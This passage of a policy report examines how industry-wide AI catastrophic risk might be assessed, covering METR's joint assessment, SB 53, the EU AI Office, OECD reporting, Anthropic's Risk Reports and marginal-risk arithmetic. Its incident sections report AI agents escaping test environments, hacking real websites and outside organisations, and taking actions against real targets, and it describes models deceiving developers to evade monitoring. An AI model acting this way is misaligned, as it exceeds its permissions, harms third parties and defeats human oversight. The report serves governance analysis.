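METR expected unauthorised operations to become harder to stop within months, so the findings from February and March were likely to become outdated quickly. It tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. Wiblin said in May that any willing company could take part.

As of early December 2026, METR had not published a second joint report or announced that the repeat had begun. METR's list of publications, *Updates*, instead shows reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, a test of OpenAI's internal safeguards and other work on individual companies. The repeat may still be under way, since the pilot's report came out three months after the pilot began. A lack of money is unlikely to explain any delay, because METR reported in August that it had raised commitments of about $71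 million in six months, partly for risk assessments.

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second risk assessment exercise that ran from August to October 2026. This appears to be the work behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which covers the narrower question of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research and development. It doesn't update the joint judgement.

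The newer assessment improved on the pilot's rules for redactions. METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. METR applied the same rule in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). For the R&D assessment, METR also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

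Readers learned from this that much was missing. METR could share its broadest conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Better rules about disclosing redactions show readers how much they are relying on the assessor's word, but do not give them the evidence.

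METR has since proposed a way for developers to work with it to produce and publish more evidence on three subjects: what a developer's internal incidents show about its agents' behaviour, whether those agents could get away with causing serious harm, and how much AI is accelerating the developer's research. If several companies adopted the proposal, their assessments would at least address the same questions.

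### Why rivals may share more with an outsider

Anthropic's redactions show the commercial reason developers hesitate to share information about risk with each other. Evidence that a model can speed up research may also help a competitor build a similar model. A neutral assessor can examine this evidence without using it to make a competing product.

Developers also worry about antitrust law, which protects competition between companies. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) examines how it might apply to AI developers in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually treat agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output as illegal whatever the justification. They judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against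 the harms.

Exchanging information can cause trouble even without a formal agreement, because it can help competitors coordinate. If two developers compared tests of their unreleased models, each might learn when the other planned to release its model and how good it would be. Both might then compete less hard.

Felstead thinks genuine safety work usually wouldn't break the law. He expects courts would uphold most joint testing and sharing of incident reports under the rule of reason. But companies may avoid the work because an investigation or lawsuit would be expensive even if they won. In 2024 Anthropic asked regulators for guidance on what safety cooperation the law allows. That December, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce federal antitrust law, withdrew the general guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they had issued in 2000.

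Developers have cooperated directly to some extent. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, but only on publicly available ones. The members of the Frontier Model Forum also have an information-sharing agreement, but few of its details are public. METR's pilot went further by giving one organisation access to the most capable internal models of four companies.

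METR's procedure avoids some of the antitrust concern. Each company gives its information to METR and decides which non-public facts METR may publish, so competitors learn those facts when the public does. An intermediary that passed one company's release plans to another would offer less protection, because the effect could be much the same as if the companies had exchanged them directly.

The legal risk would also rise if companies promised to act on the assessor's findings. Felstead discusses Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett's proposal for a "mutual auditor", an outside body that would test every participating developer's models for dangerous abilities. If one developer's model failed, the others would pause certain work too. Felstead warns that a court might see this as an agreement to restrict output, although an independent auditor and objective tests would strengthen the case for applying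 the rule of reason. METR's published procedure includes no commitment to pause.

Felstead surveys several ways to reduce the uncertainty. He writes mainly about direct cooperation between developers, but says clearer law and guidance could also help intermediaries.

| Proposal | What it would do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| An exemption modelled on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | Let companies exchange information to prevent, investigate or reduce risks from frontier models | Congress would have to pass it |
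| Use of the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 | Apply the rule of reason to joint research, and let companies that notify the authorities limit damages to actual losses instead of three times that amount | Congress would have to amend it to cover an agreed pause |
| New guidelines from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission | Explain which safety work the agencies consider acceptable | Private parties could still sue, and the agencies' priorities could change |
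| A business review by the Justice Department | Tell companies how the department may respond to a joint project they propose | It would address only the project submitted |

The first proposal fits the exchange of risk information most closely. The Law Reform Institute, a research group, had drafted a bill along these lines by May 2025, which would still let the two agencies ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct. Felstead thinks the idea has considerable merit but notes that gridlock in Congress is a real barrier. New guidelines would be quicker than legislation but less secure.

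Legal reform would not remove the commercial reasons for secrecy. Ajeya Cotra, who co-led METR's joint assessment, gave her own views in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She wrote that sharing detailed information privately with competitors is very hard "socially and legally", and that attempts at a private programme had proved very difficult. She also argued that developers learn about each other's safety work mainly from what is published, and that they need enough detail to try one another's methods on their own systems.

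By this standard, a private assessment followed by a short public judgement is not enough. METR can learn how four companies monitor their agents and use that knowledge to judge the risk, but it can't share a useful method that a company wants to keep secret. Publishing more evidence would also let outside scientists check METR's judgement. Cotra accepts that redactions and limited staff time make full openness impossible.

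An organisation trusted by several rival companies must also protect all their secrets. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about a non-public model, and they refer to it by a codename.

In August, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models and used up a substantial amount of METR's credit. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information in either case, but it treated both as near misses and spent more on security. A break-in at a joint assessor could expose several developers' secrets at once, and this danger grows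 with the number of companies taking part.

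## Public bodies that receive risk reports from many developers

METR could assess four companies because they volunteered, and any of them could have dropped out. A government can instead require every developer to send its reports to the same office. California and the European Union now do this, while the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, runs a voluntary scheme.

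A public body that receives risk reports from many developers is well placed to judge the risk from the industry as a whole. To do so, it would need a method for combining the reports, enough qualified staff, and a duty to make that judgement, or at least permission and a reason to make it.

### California's Office of Emergency Services

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, became law in September 2025. It covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Most of the reporting duties fall only on "large frontier developers", whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A well-funded startup with a powerful model but little revenue would therefore have lighter duties. The Legislature acknowledged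 that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in future, and told the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year.

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk the same way for every developer, as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

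The definition also settles part of the argument over baselines. It excludes risks from information that people can already find in a similar form, but only if the source is not a foundation model. A developer therefore can't ignore the risk from its model's advice on weapons just because a rival's model gives the same advice. However, the definition doesn't quantify "foreseeable and material", so two developers could set the threshold at very different probabilities.

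Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster-management agency, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must do this every three months unless they choose another reasonable schedule and tell the Office in writing. The Office must limit access to the summaries to staff who specifically need the information, and the state's public records law does not apply to them.

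SB 53 does not specify a format for the summaries or a method for the assessments behind them. Each large developer must describe its approach to internal use in its published safety framework and follow that framework. In an analysis of the bill's public disclosures, the California State Assembly noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for them either. In its findings, the Legislature called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but SB 53 did little to standardise the reporting it made mandatory.

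### California's yearly report covers incidents

From 1 January 2027, the Office must produce a yearly report with anonymised and aggregated information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed since the previous report. SB 53 does not require this report to include the risk summaries. The Attorney General will produce a separate yearly report on warnings from developers' employees.

The law also requires the Office to review the incident reports that developers send, but states no duty to review their risk summaries. The Office may pass incident reports and employees' warnings to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but the provision allowing this does not mention the summaries.

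Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

- Somebody gains access to a model's weights, alters them or takes them without permission, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

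Developers have 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

These definitions would exclude many near misses. Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that in the summer of 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and that an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. If nobody is hurt and the damage is well below $1 billion, a break-in of this kind would count in California only if it met the test for deception. The yearly report could therefore leave out some of the most useful evidence about loss of control.

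A low count of incidents would also be weak evidence that the risk is low. At the combined yearly risk of 3.47% in the earlier illustration, the chance of going ten years without a catastrophe would be about 70%. Reports of deception would probably be more frequent and so more informative, but their number would depend partly on how hard each company looked for it.

Anonymising the figures also prevents readers from working out any developer's contribution to the risk. If the report gave a total of five incidents, readers could not tell whether five companies had one each or one company had all five.

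SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to aggregate information about incidents, but it does not require the Office to combine risk assessments or provide a method for doing so. The law sets no staffing level for the work and does not expressly let the Office demand the full assessment behind a summary or test a model itself. Developers do have some reason to be truthful, because the Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation, including materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

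### What the EU's AI Office receives

The EU's AI Act places special obligations on providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers can show they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. The code's safety and security chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires providers who follow it to send a Model Report to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, by the time they put a model on the EU market.

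| Part of the Model Report | What the developer must provide |
|---|---|
| The model | Its design, training, abilities and tendencies, and how people use it, including to develop or oversee other models |
| The decision to go ahead | Why the developer considers the risks acceptable, what safety margin it used, and what would undermine its reasoning |
| Risk estimates and tests | The probability and severity of each risk, all relevant test results, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test |
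| Safeguards | Every safety and security measure, including the limitations of the safety measures |
| Outside assessment | Available reports from independent evaluators and security reviewers, or a justification if no independent evaluator took part |
| The next six months | How the developer plans to improve the model, and how later models may differ |
| Wider effects | Whether the model materially changes the "systemic risk landscape" |

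The Office receives far more information than California's summaries contain. Developers may remove information only where national security laws require it. The random samples let officials check for themselves how a model behaved in a test. Developers can delay the full report by up to 15 business days if they act in good faith and send an interim version. They must normally update the report on their most capable models at least every six months.

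The Code removes one mismatch between developers' assessments by requiring every signatory to the safety chapter to consider the same four threats: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. But developers still define their own risk tiers and choose the form of their estimates, so the Office can't directly combine their results in one calculation.

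The last row of the table comes closest to an industry-wide view. The Code's examples include new ways to improve models' abilities, more efficient designs, and models whose chains of thought are harder for people to read. Discoveries like these can spread to other companies. If several developers reported in the same year that their models' reasoning had become harder to read, the Office could conclude that a safeguard many companies rely on was weakening.

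Signatories must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their existing models have reached. The Office might see from these forecasts that several companies expect a dangerous new ability at about the same time, though it would first have to work out whether their tiers are comparable.

The Code lets findings about the whole industry influence individual assessments, because signatories must take account of relevant information from the AI Office or its expert advisers when they identify risks. However, the Code places its duties on developers. It neither requires the Office to combine their reports nor sets out a method for doing so.

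### Who reports to the AI Office

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. DeepSeek is not on the list, and *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Meta has not signed. Companies that put qualifying models on the EU market without signing must still comply with the AI Act, but they have to show compliance in another way, so their documents may be harder to compare with signatories' Model Reports.

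The Office will get fewer reports about the most dangerous models than there are signatories, because the safety chapter is relevant only to providers of models with systemic risk. The experts who led its drafting assumed there would be between 5 and 15 such providers. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the Act's computing threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to keep focusing on the most advanced ones. Otherwise the Office could receive many reports on models that add little to the total risk.

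The reports also miss part of what happens inside companies. Under the Code, a developer must assess its models throughout development, but the Model Report is due only when it puts a model on the market. California's summaries could fill some of this gap, but neither body automatically receives the other's files, and confidentiality rules protect both sets.

### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026, the AI Office gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can investigate providers, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Procedures for evaluating models followed on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). They cover technical access to a model and the appointment of independent experts. The AI Office therefore has ways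 to test a developer's account that SB 53 does not give California's Office of Emergency Services.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported that the requests went to dozens of companies. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. If the Office asked every provider the same questions, the answers may be easier to compare than the Model Reports.

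By mid-October the Commission was also investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's break-ins, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Constantin reported that both companies had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office judged insufficient. Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover model testing because it exempts research. If they are right, the Office may have the least authority over a model before its release, when outsiders also know the least about it.

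The Commission has strong powers over individual models. In September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). But a regulator can act against one model without knowing the combined risk from all of them, so active enforcement would not by itself show that anyone was estimating the industry-wide risk.

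### Staff and expert advice in the EU

In July 2026 the AI Office had 145 staff, including 38 in its AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance, according to Soares. The Commission had proposed another 38 posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. The experts who drafted the safety chapter had recommended 100 staff for the safety unit alone. A report by the group Pour Demain found the projected staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

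Forming an industry-wide judgement would compete with more urgent work. In their 2025 statement, the drafters wrote that the Office's staff constantly faced pressing deadlines and that it was "nobody's job" to scan developments at the frontier and consider what they meant for the Office. They proposed a separate unit to do this. Such a unit could also look for patterns across Model Reports, which a team checking one company's compliance may have little reason to do.

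The Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser, and it can now draw on a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The panel held a special meeting on 9 October to discuss incidents in which developers lost control of models, according to the European Commission. The same experts can therefore learn about incidents at different companies.

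A simple majority of the panel's members can also send the Commission an alert about a model, and a third of them can authorise a request for information, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. An alert has to give reasons and identify the provider, so it suits a dangerous model better than a danger that builds up across several companies, none of which stands out.

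The AI Office has the access and legal powers to attempt an industry-wide judgement, and some of the staff it would need. It would still have to choose a method and make the work a priority.

### The OECD's common questionnaire

In 2023, through the Hiroshima Process, the G7 countries agreed a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. In February 2025 the OECD launched a reporting framework to show how organisations were applying the code. Participants answer a common questionnaire, which includes questions about how they identify and manage risks, secure their systems, govern themselves and handle incidents. The OECD publishes their answers.

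The OECD's first analysis of the answers, *How are AI developers managing risks?* (2025), covered 20 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Japanese companies such as Fujitsu and NEC. The OECD found that participants used many methods to evaluate risk, including technical tests, attempts to break their own systems, and consultation with outside experts. Tools for marking AI-generated content were at an early stage, except at some larger technology companies.

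Of the three bodies, the OECD has done the most to publish a comparison between organisations, but it compared their practices and did not estimate the combined risk they pose. Participants describe their work in their own words, and the questionnaire does not require them to estimate the probability of a common set of harms. The group also mixes frontier developers with companies that mainly build or use less advanced systems, so the number of participants that test their models could rise because more small companies joined, even if the frontier developers changed nothing.

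Because the OECD publishes the answers, researchers can compare what different companies wrote in reply to the same question, and developers can copy a rival's practice. The confidential schemes do not allow outsiders to do this. But companies writing for the public have a reason to leave out their most sensitive evidence, so the OECD's scheme is better suited to spreading good practice than to estimating industry-wide risk.

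### Is collecting the reports enough?

A supporter of these schemes could argue that the main obstacle to judging risk across the industry is access to information, and that once one office has the reports, its staff can work out how to combine them. Even without a formula, someone who reads ten reports can notice that six developers rely on the same safeguard, or that one has skipped a test the others all run. A single developer could not easily learn this from its own records.

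This is a good reason to collect the reports, but officials could not calculate a total from them while developers use different scales and periods. The AI Office has the power to request information, so it could ask each company for a yearly probability of the same event. California's Office could perhaps design a common form for the summaries it receives, since SB 53 requires it to set up the system for submitting them, but the law does not clearly authorize it to demand particular figures.

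Confidentiality is a bigger obstacle to checking the combined result than to producing it. Officials can use evidence that the public never sees, as METR can. But if an office concluded that the total risk was acceptable, the public would have to trust its judgement. Publishing aggregated figures would help only a little. There are few large developers, so a detailed total might reveal which one had an incident, and the office would have reason to keep the figures vague.

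Adding up the risks in these reports could give a misleading total even if every report were accurate, because each set of reports has gaps. California's internal-use summaries leave out developers with lower revenue, the EU's Model Reports leave out models that never reach its market, and the answers the OECD collects leave out anyone who chose not to take part. An office that added up only the reports it had received would in effect assume that everyone else posed no risk. It would do better to estimate the missing developers' risk from public tests and state how uncertain that estimate was.

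The reports would also not show how the developers' risks are connected. A company may not know which suppliers and training methods it shares with its rivals, but an office with all the reports could look for overlaps if it had asked every company which ones it uses.

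## Anthropic's Risk Reports and a developer's own share of the risk

An office that knew the total risk from all developers would still have to work out how much each one adds. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has included rules for considering the company's own share of the risk since version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Version 3.4, from 8 July, was still the latest when Anthropic last updated its policy page on 2 December.

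### Company plans and industry-wide recommendations

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, set out levels of model ability and the safeguards each level required. The company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. The promise did not depend on what other developers did.

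Version 3 instead has two lists, which cover the same four capability thresholds. One contains what Anthropic expects to do regardless of what its rivals do. The other contains "ambitious industry-wide recommendations" for every frontier developer, which Anthropic does not commit to following alone.

| What a model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for every developer |
|---|---|---|
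| Help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve its current safeguards, including filters and access controls | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Replace the scarce experts needed to design new weapons of these kinds | Apply safeguards at least as strong to a wider set of uses, and advise policymakers on detection and response | Make the same argument for well-funded teams |
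| Work with enough access and independence to make serious sabotage plausible | Report on its models' abilities and behaviour, its monitoring and the level of risk | Make a strong argument that AI systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| Automate research in key fields, or speed it up dramatically | Attempt ambitious security research, log all critical AI development centrally and publish findings for outside review | Make a strong argument that even state-backed teams and company insiders, including the chief executive, will not gain significant help in causing a catastrophe |

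The gap between the lists is clearest in security. Anthropic thinks that protecting a model in the second row would probably require roughly the fourth of five security levels defined by RAND, a research institute, but its own plan promises only safeguards at least as strong as its current ones. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, the current safeguards are designed to stop criminals, activists and corporate spies from stealing model weights, but not governments with newly discovered ways of breaking in. Anthropic thinks no frontier developer can yet stop such attackers.

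Anthropic attributes the split to a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all developers took a precaution, but a developer that takes it alone may lose out without making the world safer. It thinks outside bodies should eventually decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. In the meantime, it promises to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap with goals for its own safeguards. It will grade itself against these goals, but it says explicitly that they are not hard commitments.

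### What a Risk Report must contain

In each Risk Report, Anthropic must analyse the absolute risk that remains from each threat after its safeguards, assess the overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. It must also set out its evidence, describe its safeguards and disclose noteworthy cases where its practice differed from what it had previously reported. If, between reports, Anthropic decides that a model its staff use poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

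The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each report. At least 200 employees receive the full text, so if the public version were misleading, many people inside the company could criticize it.

Anthropic must provide further analysis if it has determined that AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry and it is relying partly on its marginal risk to justify going ahead. It must explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how that comparison affected its assessment, and what benefits come from continuing. It must also describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

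If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report too. The Trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and can appoint some of its directors. Requiring the Trust's approval is a real check on the argument from marginal risk, which any company would find convenient. But Anthropic itself decides whether the conditions hold, and there is no agreed method for judging the industry-wide risk. If Anthropic underestimates that risk, it won't begin the extra analysis.

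### When outsiders review a report

Anthropic must obtain a full external review only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and has significant redactions, or when the Trust asks for one. Redactions are significant if they prevent a reader of the public version from meaningfully judging whether to agree with its conclusions. The Trust approves the choice of reviewers, who must have relevant expertise and no financial interest in Anthropic. Reviewers receive a nearly unredacted version and comment on its reasoning, its conclusions and whether Anthropic was right to withhold what it did. They may not publish confidential information, but are otherwise free to criticise.

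The reviews so far have been narrower. METR (2026) examined the February report's argument that the catastrophic risk from models automating research and development was very low. METR did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion, and it had significant concerns about the argument's rigour.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust did not request a review of the August report. METR reviewed two parts of it anyway. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on the internal version of the report and called their work relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, which is more power than the policy's full procedure would give it, but it removed nothing.

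In its separate review of the section on automated research, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Each review covered one threat from one company, so neither could check Anthropic's share of an industry-wide total.

### Promises that depend on competitors

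Anthropic has also made commitments that apply only if its rivals are in a certain position. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, those that cross the threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses that threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost.

The threshold also covers a dramatic acceleration in AI progress, which would require Anthropic to see or expect progress at twice the normal rate, or two years' progress in one, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the change. If better methods and more computing power made AI development nine times more effective in a normal year, a year at double the rate would make it 81 times more effective (9 × 9).

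Anthropic promises that if it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. It may end the delay once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

If Anthropic instead has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for safety, it promises to match or exceed their overall risk reduction, again delaying if necessary. Finally, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up if one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, but it will not necessarily delay.

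The most likely situation falls between these cases. Several companies are close together, some have weak safeguards, and none knows enough about the others to be sure. Anthropic has not committed to delaying in that situation, though it says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances. Conditional promises could still help if several developers made them and published good evidence about their safeguards, but they would have no effect if every developer waited for the others to go first.

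### The August 2026 report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August is 186 pages long. The company published it on 14 August, and it covers the period up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The report also covers Model 2, an internal system that Mowshowitz describes as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, which was Anthropic's strongest released model at the time. On a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%.

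Anthropic rated none of the four threats it assessed above "low", according to ai.rud.is. It raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". It also rated novel chemical and biological weapons "low", with substantial uncertainty, and automated research "low", though its best tests had become too easy to measure further progress. The four threats do not include cyberattacks, so these ratings would not show Anthropic's share of a total risk that included cyberattacks.

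The argument about misalignment starts from a formula. Anthropic divides the problem into misalignment it knows about, unknown misalignment that appears across many situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular ones. For each kind:

Risk = P(it occurs) × expected harm if it occurs × fraction of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Mowshowitz accepts the formula as true by definition but doubts that anyone can measure its parts. For example, one of Anthropic's supporting claims is that safeguards are "likely" to mitigate catastrophic harm from known misalignment. "Likely" could describe safeguards that prevent 99% of the harm or 90%, but the formula's last term would be 1% in the first case and 10% in the second, making the risk ten times as high.

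Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported a rating of "very low". It raised the rating mainly because of a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The institute ran a hacking challenge 122 times on several models that had internet access and weakened safeguards. In ten runs, the models took a total of 19 actions against real targets. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and a model from OpenAI took the other two. These counts do not measure either company's share of the risk, partly because they depend on how often the institute tested each model.

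Mowshowitz also questions how much Anthropic would notice. In one set of tests, its models had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic found out only after a similar failure at OpenAI prompted a large review of past tests.

The ratings above are for absolute risk. Mowshowitz welcomed Anthropic's discussion of marginal risk as well, and the report has a section on the benefits of Anthropic being a frontier developer. But the ratings are in words, so they cannot be converted into a share of the total risk. An earlier edition of Anthropic's policy page said that Risk Reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models".

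### Marginal risk when one model can replace another

In the earlier illustration, developers A, B and C had yearly risks of 2%, 1% and 0.5%, and their failures were separate events, as with AI systems that escape their own developers' control. If the risk instead comes from misuse, and anyone planning an attack uses the most useful model available, the developers' models are substitutes. The total yearly risk is then the risk from the most dangerous model, which is 2%.

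| Who stops | Risk that remains | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 1 point |
| B | 2% | None |
| C | 2% | None |
| All three | 0% | 2 points |

A's marginal risk is one percentage point, because attackers would move to B's model if A's disappeared. B and C have marginal risks of zero. The three marginal risks add up to one point, but the total risk is two points, so half of it is not attributed to any developer.

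With three equal developers at 2%, every marginal risk is zero, although the yearly chance of a catastrophe is still 2%.

The same arithmetic applies to safeguards. If B alone cut its risk to 0.5%, the total would not change. If A alone made that cut, the total would fall to 1%, because B's model would now be the most dangerous. If both did, the total would fall by 1.5 points to 0.5%, compared with 1 point for the two separate cuts combined. A company that considers only its own marginal effect will miss this difference.

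ai.rud.is gives a possible real example. Anthropic limits Mythos 5 to invited users, but the blogger considers GLM 5.3, a model without that restriction, equally capable. If that is right, and GLM 5.3 is as useful to attackers, withholding Mythos 5 prevents little misuse. Anthropic could use the same comparison to justify a wider release, and so could any other company with a model of similar ability.

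Marginal risk is much less misleading when failures are independent. The three developers' combined risk was 3.47% in that case, and it would be about 1.50% without A. A's marginal risk is 1.97 percentage points, almost all of its absolute risk of 2%. A company whose AI might escape its control can't excuse much of that risk by pointing to its rivals, because their systems would not have escaped in its place. A single figure for the whole company would hide this difference between misalignment and weapons, so the two need separate marginal analyses.

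### The Shapley value

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a total among several contributors in 1953. Imagine that the developers enter the market one at a time, and record how much each adds to the total on entering. Repeat this for every possible order of entry, then take each developer's average. For three substitutes there are six orders:

| Order of entry | A adds | B adds | C adds |
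|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C, B, A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Average, in percentage points** | **1.42** | **0.42** | **0.17** |

When C enters first, for example, it raises the risk from zero to 0.5%. If A enters next, it adds 1.5 points, bringing the risk to 2%, and B then adds nothing. The averages add up to the full two points, apart from rounding. Three equal developers would each have a share of about 0.67 points instead of zero.

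A developer's marginal risk is the risk it adds when all the other developers are already present. The Shapley value averages the risk the developer adds over every possible order of entry, so the developer's share is not based only on the case where its rivals came first.

The Shapley value gives B a 0.42-point share of the risk, even though closing B would not reduce the risk while A remained. A government deciding whether to restrict one company therefore needs the marginal figure, calculated with honest assumptions about how everyone else would react. The Shapley value is better suited to dividing a shared cost, such as a levy to pay for defences against pandemics.

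A developer's share also depends on who else is in the market. If a fourth company entered the market with a model as dangerous as A's, the total would stay at 2%, but A's share would fall from 1.42 points to 0.79 even though A's own models and safeguards hadn't changed.

The method also needs an estimate of the total risk for every possible group of developers, which is much more information than separate company assessments contain. Three developers form seven groups, but the twelve with published safety frameworks in December 2025 form 4,095. A simple rule such as "attackers choose the most dangerous model" can supply all those totals, but the accuracy of the shares then depends on the accuracy of the rule. Real attackers may not know which model would help them most, may be unable to get access to it, or may combine several.

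### How finance measures one bank's contribution

Economists faced a similar problem after the financial crisis of 2008. A bank can look safe by itself and still make a crisis worse, because other banks have lent to it or hold the same assets. The measures economists developed measure different things, and each needs data that are mostly unavailable for AI.

| Measure | What it estimates | Data it needs | What AI lacks |
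|---|---|---|---|
| ΔCoVaR (read "delta CoVaR") | How much worse the system's bad-case losses are when one bank is in distress than when it is in its normal state | Long records of market prices and bank returns | A record of how trouble at one developer goes with trouble elsewhere |
| Marginal expected shortfall | A bank's average loss on the market's worst days, such as the worst 5% | Daily share prices | Frequent, measurable "bad days" for catastrophic risk |
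| SRISK | The capital a bank would be short of after a long, severe market fall | Share prices, debts and the bank's size | An agreed equivalent of capital, which absorbs losses |
| Shapley value | The average loss a bank adds over all orders of entry | Estimated losses for every group of banks | Estimated risks for groups of developers |
| Regulators' score for globally important banks | A bank's size, links, complexity, cross-border business and how hard it is to replace | Figures that banks report to supervisors every year | Standard reporting of comparable facts |

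ΔCoVaR, which the economists Tobias Adrian and Markus Brunnermeier devised, compares the financial system in two conditions, but does not by itself show that the bank caused the difference. If falling house prices hurt one bank and all its competitors, the measure would be high even if that bank had harmed nobody. An AI version would have the same problem if a shared training method made several companies' models dangerous.

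Unlike simple marginal risk, marginal expected shortfall can be added up across banks. When analysts weight the banks by size, the total equals the whole system's expected loss on the worst 5% of trading days. Analysts can estimate this because those days provide about twelve observations a year, but AI has no comparable record.

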